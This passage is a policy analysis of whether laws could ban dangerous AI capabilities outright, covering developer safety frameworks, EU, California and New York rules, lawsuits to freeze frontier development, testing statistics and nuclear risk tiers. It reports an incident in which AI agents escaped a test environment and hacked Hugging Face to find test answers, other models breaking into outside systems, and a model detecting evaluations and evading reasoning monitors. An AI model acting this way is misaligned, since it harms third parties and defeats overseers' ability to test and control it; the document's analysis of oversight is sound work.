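OpenAI describes a disaster it wants to avoid, but the main gap is that it doesn't say what chance of one it would tolerate. If a disaster would kill 5,000 people, a 1% chance of it means 50 expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance means 0.005. A negligible-risk standard for pesticides specifies a tolerable probability, so people can argue about whether a pesticide meets it. The developers also didn't set firm numbers for their safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

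The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. SaferAI described its criteria as an aspiration and took them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. It graded companies' written commitments, not their practice, and it graded Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the later rewrite. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. But the developers could have scored much higher by adopting provisions already in use, since a framework that combined the best of them would have scored 54%.

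The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published a harsher criticism, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, in which Collman, Rogero and Brewer give their own views. They examined five frameworks and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan for estimating it. They argue that a test score shows the minimum a model can do, but companies treat it as the maximum. They also object that developers guard against a list of foreseeable dangers without estimating the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. The paper also notes that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

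Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical risk estimates even if they are guesses, as NASA often does for the chance of a catastrophic failure. They suspect that companies avoid this because an honest estimate would show that continuing is reckless, but the gaps in the frameworks don't prove that motive.

Developers usually answer that the science isn't ready. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. In 2025 it said its staff disagreed about the size of the biological risk and about whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it. Google DeepMind set no acceptable level of risk for misaligned models because it regarded its thresholds for them as exploratory. Meta said it hoped publishing its approach would encourage research on measuring risks and benefits.

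This answer has some merit, because risk estimates for perchloroethylene varied enormously with the assumptions, and scientists had far more data on that chemical than anyone has on AI-assisted pandemics. But Anthropic's current policy requires it to decide whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, and it can't do that without some idea of how large the risk is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely" in its headings on misaligned models. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in a hundred, and another may take it to mean one in a million. Publishing a range, even a wide one, would at least show these readers that they disagree.

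## What a zero-tolerance law on dangerous AI capabilities would require

No AI statute in the European Union, California or New York forbids a model just because testers have detected a dangerous capability in it. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, but a developer can obey such a ban whatever its model can do. For dangerous capabilities, lawmakers have required developers to assess the risk, and have defined unacceptable risk in words rather than numbers.

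### "Acceptable", "material" and "unreasonable"

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Under the code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are "acceptable" by criteria it writes itself. It normally has to define measurable tiers of risk, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. The code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster. It also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus among experts on what that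 means. Risk management usually aims for an "acceptable" level of risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), but older industries have had longer to agree on what the word requires.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains their thresholds, and follow it. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about the risk, but not for choosing a lenient threshold.

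New York came closer to a ban with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's.

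| Rule | Operative words | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks must be "acceptable" | No release until the company determines that they are |
| California, SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish a framework and follow it |
| New York, 2025 bill | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No deployment |
| New York, amended law | Close to California's | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

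Even the dropped ban was far from zero tolerance, because a developer could have argued that a small risk was reasonable. Words like "reasonable" work as a de minimis exception without a numerical threshold. The EU code is the strictest of the rules that survived because it allows release only if the risk is judged acceptable, but the company makes that judgment first.

### The July 2026 escape

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI was running a safety evaluation that led to the first big test of the EU rules. It was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking to find out the most they could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model not yet released, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* (2026).

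OpenAI had restricted the models' network access but not cut it off, because the models needed to install software. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) found an unknown flaw in the server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

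OpenAI notified the European Commission. By July 23, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed the notification and praised the company's cooperation, but he would not describe what the Commission and OpenAI had discussed. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, did not gain its enforcement powers until August 2.

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, which takes much less skill than finding an unknown flaw.

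The AI Office has moved in stages since then:

- On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale.
- In October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.
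- On November 6 it sent both companies further questions about the incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises.
- On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings, perhaps that month or in January.

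Bloomberg dates the questions about the break-ins to October, but Virkkunen's account suggests that the detailed ones came in November. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. By December 6 it had announced no proceedings and was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some legal experts disagree. On the official's reading, the escape could bring the model under the Act, but the hacking ability that made it possible would not have done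 so if OpenAI had found it in a properly sealed test. A zero-tolerance law on capabilities would have to cover models still in the laboratory, which the present law mostly does not.

Regulators would also have to learn of the findings. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies must report "serious incidents", but the law leaves room for argument about which incidents qualify. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. It did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed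 A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the incident was serious enough to require a report.

### Red lines and intolerable risks

Several proposals would go further than these laws. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose supporters regard some risks as so bad that governments should prohibit them instead of managing them.

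Those treaties are less absolute than people tend to think. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous virus. The landmine treaty lets governments keep some mines to train people in clearing them. Arms-control negotiators had to allow legitimate uses and testing, and an AI treaty would need to allow them too.

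The best-known AI red lines also contain words of degree. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed that no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Someone would have to decide what counts as substantial or serious. Their line on self-improvement was closer to zero tolerance, since it would forbid any system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, however small the improvement.

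In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the US midterm elections, though the Commission's president expects talks with Congress to take time.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

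On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. One of them was Public Citizen, which won the 1987 case against the FDA over two dyes. The non-profits want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day they sued (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). They also want AI systems barred from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

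Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July escape and lists other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a warning to Anthropic's investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

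Public Citizen could rely on a flat ban in the dye case, but no law bans dangerous AI models in this way. The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on a general California law against unlawful and unfair business practices, and argue that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance. By November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

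Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the injunction will be hard to win. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines, though nobody can predict those with certainty either. This answers the general claim well, but it is less convincing for agents that had just escaped from a test. Regulators also would not approve an aircraft whose maker talked of a 25% chance of disaster, as Amodei has for AI, although his figure covers the whole future of AI rather than the next model.

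A freeze would also fall short of zero tolerance, because it would leave every existing model in use, including any involved in the break-ins. It would also block new models that might be safer. The Delaney Clause had a similar effect on fungicides. The order would measure each company against its own best model, so the leader could keep selling the most dangerous system of the five while a competitor could not build its equal.

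Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want something closer to a true zero-risk standard. They have asked courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No developer could meet that condition if "ensure" means removing all doubt. Florida asked for less in its own case, where it wants OpenAI to develop new models only under outside oversight.

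### One model under four rules

What the law would require depends heavily on the kind of rule. Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a hazardous task, such as breaking into a chemical plant's control system, and it succeeds in 2 of 10,000 attempts.

| Rule | What decides the outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on any presence | Whether the model has ever succeeded | Forbidden |
| Clean test of 1,000 attempts | Whether it succeeds in that test | Passes about 82% of the time |
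| Numerical risk ceiling | Estimates of use and harm | Depends on the estimates |
| Action level of 1 in 10,000 | Whether the success rate reaches that level | Allowed, with safeguards |

The ban is less simple than it looks, because the model is illegal only because someone made 10,000 attempts. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would probably have seen no successes, since the chance of that is 0.9998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 82%. Unless the law fixes the number of attempts, "any presence" means whatever the most persistent tester can find, just as compliance with the EU's ban on chloramphenicol once depended on which laboratory tested the shrimp. If the law does fix a number, the ban becomes the same as the second rule.

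If a company facing the second rule may repeat a failed test once without changing the model, its chance of passing rises from 82% to 97%. By the rule of three, the regulator would need about 15,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching this model. These estimates are uncertain because they are based on only two successes. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as 1 in 41,000 or as high as 1 in 1,400.

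The third rule requires information that no test of the model can provide. Suppose the law allows a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000 that the model causes an accident or attack that kills 100 people. To apply this limit, the regulator has to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model and how often successful misuse would lead to such a disaster.

| Estimate | Harmful attempts a year | Successes a year | Chance that a success leads to disaster | Yearly chance of disaster |
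| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 500 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Middle | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| High | 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The model passes easily on the low estimate and fails by a factor of 1,000 on the high one, though none of these inputs is obviously unreasonable.

Under the fourth rule, the developer must add safeguards because the model's rate is above the action level. If the safeguards stop 95% of harmful attempts, the middle estimate falls to 1 in 200,000, which is under the ceiling, but the high estimate falls only to 1 in 2,000. An action level triggers a quick response without an argument about the whole chain of harm, but it can't show that the response was enough.

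The same success rate can be much more dangerous for one task than for another. If a program's hacking attempts succeed once in 5,000 tries on average, a hacker can let it make 5,000 attempts and check automatically whether any worked, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who wants to make a virus can't try 5,000 recipes in a laboratory. A law that permitted the same rate for every kind of task would be too lax about hacking, too strict about biology, or both.

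### False alarms and missed capabilities

Regulators would test for many dangers at once, and each test can give a wrong result. Suppose harmless models each take 50 tests, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a rule that blocked a model after any positive result would block about 64% of these harmless models (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>).

Repeating each positive test, and counting it only if the second result is also positive, cuts the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the 50 tests to about 2%. But it also misses more real dangers, because a test that catches a real capability 90% of the time catches it twice in a row only 81% of the time. Repetition also doesn't correct a faulty test. If the grading program marks a useless recipe as a working one, it may do so every time.

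Chemists have these problems too, but unlike the amount of a drug in a piece of shrimp, a model's result depends on who tests it. A skilled tester may get an answer that a beginner never sees. The result also depends on how testers let the model work. In the July incident, OpenAI's two models generated more than 700 agents that worked together, according to ECO. A test of one agent working alone, or of the models with their safeguards on, might have missed what they could do.

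Capability can also grow after the test, as users add better tools. Suppose a model passes in January, and in June an outside programmer releases a tool that lets it complete the forbidden task. A law that applied only at release wouldn't cover this, while one that applied continuously could make the model illegal overnight because of something its developer didn't make.

Models also don't always behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If a model holds back whenever it detects a test, the rule of three becomes unreliable, because 15,000 clean attempts are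 no better evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves than 1,000.

A zero-tolerance law would need to define how to test for a dangerous capability, as well as ban it. Legislators, or an agency acting for them, would have to specify the task, the number of attempts, the tools and what access testers get to a version without safeguards. They would also have to decide how to confirm a positive result and when to test again. They would need containment rules because a thorough test of a dangerous model can do harm, as Hugging Face learned. Testers would need legal protection where the test itself is a crime, as with illegal images.

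### Does the comparison with food favour a ban?

The case for a bright line is stronger for AI than it was for dyes or shrimp, because the possible harm is far larger and some of it can't be undone. The FDA could be wrong about Red No. 3 for 35 years without causing a disaster. It can also recall a batch of soup, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, or a virus once it is spreading.

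The other reason for a ban is that the estimates are poor. The figures in the example differ by a factor of 10,000, and the company with the most to gain would usually know the most about the inputs. Under a ban, the public doesn't have to argue over the estimates, which it would probably do unsuccessfully. Arthur Flemming defended the Delaney Clause for much the same reason.

Critics can reply that if nobody can estimate the harm from a capability, nobody knows whether a trace of it matters, and a ban would block useful models more or less at random. They can add that whether a model has a "dangerous capability" is harder to establish than whether a shrimp contains a drug, so regulators and developers would end up disputing definitions instead of estimates.

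The best answer for defenders of a ban is to prohibit a specific event, such as a model entering a stranger's computer without permission. Server logs are usually enough to establish whether this happened, so no one has to estimate how dangerous the model is in general. The Commission official's reading of the AI Act comes close to this approach. Such a rule makes good sense for break-ins, where the first offence may do limited damage. It would be useless against a pandemic, because the first event would be the disaster.

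Dual use is a harder problem for a ban. Orange No. 17 only coloured lipstick, so consumers lost little when it was banned. But hacking skills are also useful for repairing software, and much of the knowledge needed to make a virus is also needed to make a vaccine. Supporters of a ban could reply that the law could forbid general release and license vetted users, as some developers already do voluntarily. That would avoid much of the loss, but the law would then allow the capability to exist and only regulate access to it.

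Rival suppliers would also weaken a zero-tolerance law, because a terrorist needs only one capable model. Removing one of five equally capable models achieves little, whereas rejecting one shipment of contaminated shrimp at the border reduces how much of the contaminant people eat, even if other shipments get through. A law can bind every company that sells in a market, unlike one company's promise to pause, but it can't bind developers who never sell there or remove model weights that are already public.

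Developers can't easily close the gap by agreement either. Several company leaders said in October that they would support an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Supporters of a ban can fairly cite this as a reason for a law. If rivals were months behind, even a partial ban would give software makers some time to repair flaws.

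A ban would also give developers a reason to test less, as critics say the American Listeria rule does for food companies. If a single success forced a company to withdraw its model, the company would rather make 1,000 attempts than 15,000. For the model in the example, the shorter test has an 82% chance of finding no successes, while the longer one has only a 5% chance.

Defenders reply that the law should take the choice away from the company. Virkkunen says the AI Act already obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, and Mondaq says the AI Office can run its own evaluation if a company's information is insufficient. The EU code also makes it less risky for companies to be honest. Hennis notes that its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and that they must take near misses into account when they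 reassess risk. These provisions help, but outside testers still depend on the developer for access and for hints about where to look. If a positive result meant certain withdrawal, the developer would have little reason to volunteer either.

### Nuclear regulation's numerical tiers

Nuclear safety regulators also deal with rare disasters, and they don't demand zero risk. Britain divides risk into three tiers. For a member of the public, a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

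The British nuclear regulator has separate figures for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. The upper level for a site is a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, which the example uses as its ceiling, and the long-term objective is 1 in 10 million. On the middle estimate, the invented model's risk is ten times the upper level. Safeguards that stop 95% of harmful attempts would bring it into the middle tier, between the two figures. The developer could then release the model but would have to keep adding precautions, which neither a ban nor a single ceiling would require.

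Engineers get such small numbers by breaking an accident into steps. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large use of this method, according to Jackson and colleagues. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and its backup once in 100, both fail together once in 100,000, as long as the failures are independent. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not independent, because one tsunami disabled the main equipment and most of the backups.

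The operating record of the world's power reactors, about 20,000 reactor-years, gives a rough check on the results. A common American benchmark for serious core damage, 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, would imply about two cases in that time. There have been at least five, counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. Even though many of the world's reactors were not built to meet the benchmark, this count is less than three times the implied number, whereas the AI example has a 10,000-fold range.

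Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer easily. It works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings. Attackers also adapt when a safeguard stops them, unlike mechanical parts such as pumps. One adaptation they describe is to trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm, then assign the risk to a band and record the assumptions, instead of calculating a single probability. Bands would suit a system of tiers, but someone would still have to decide how to treat a model whose estimates span all three tiers.

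Supporters of a bright line can object that the tiers bring back all the disputed estimates. Nuclear regulators partly address this problem by requiring the operator to make the safety case before it may run the reactor, so poor evidence counts against the applicant. California's law has no such step, and under the EU code the company makes the first determination itself. If AI developers needed a licence on nuclear terms, the developer in the example would have to show why fewer than 50,000 people a year would try to misuse its model, instead of the regulator having to prove that figure.
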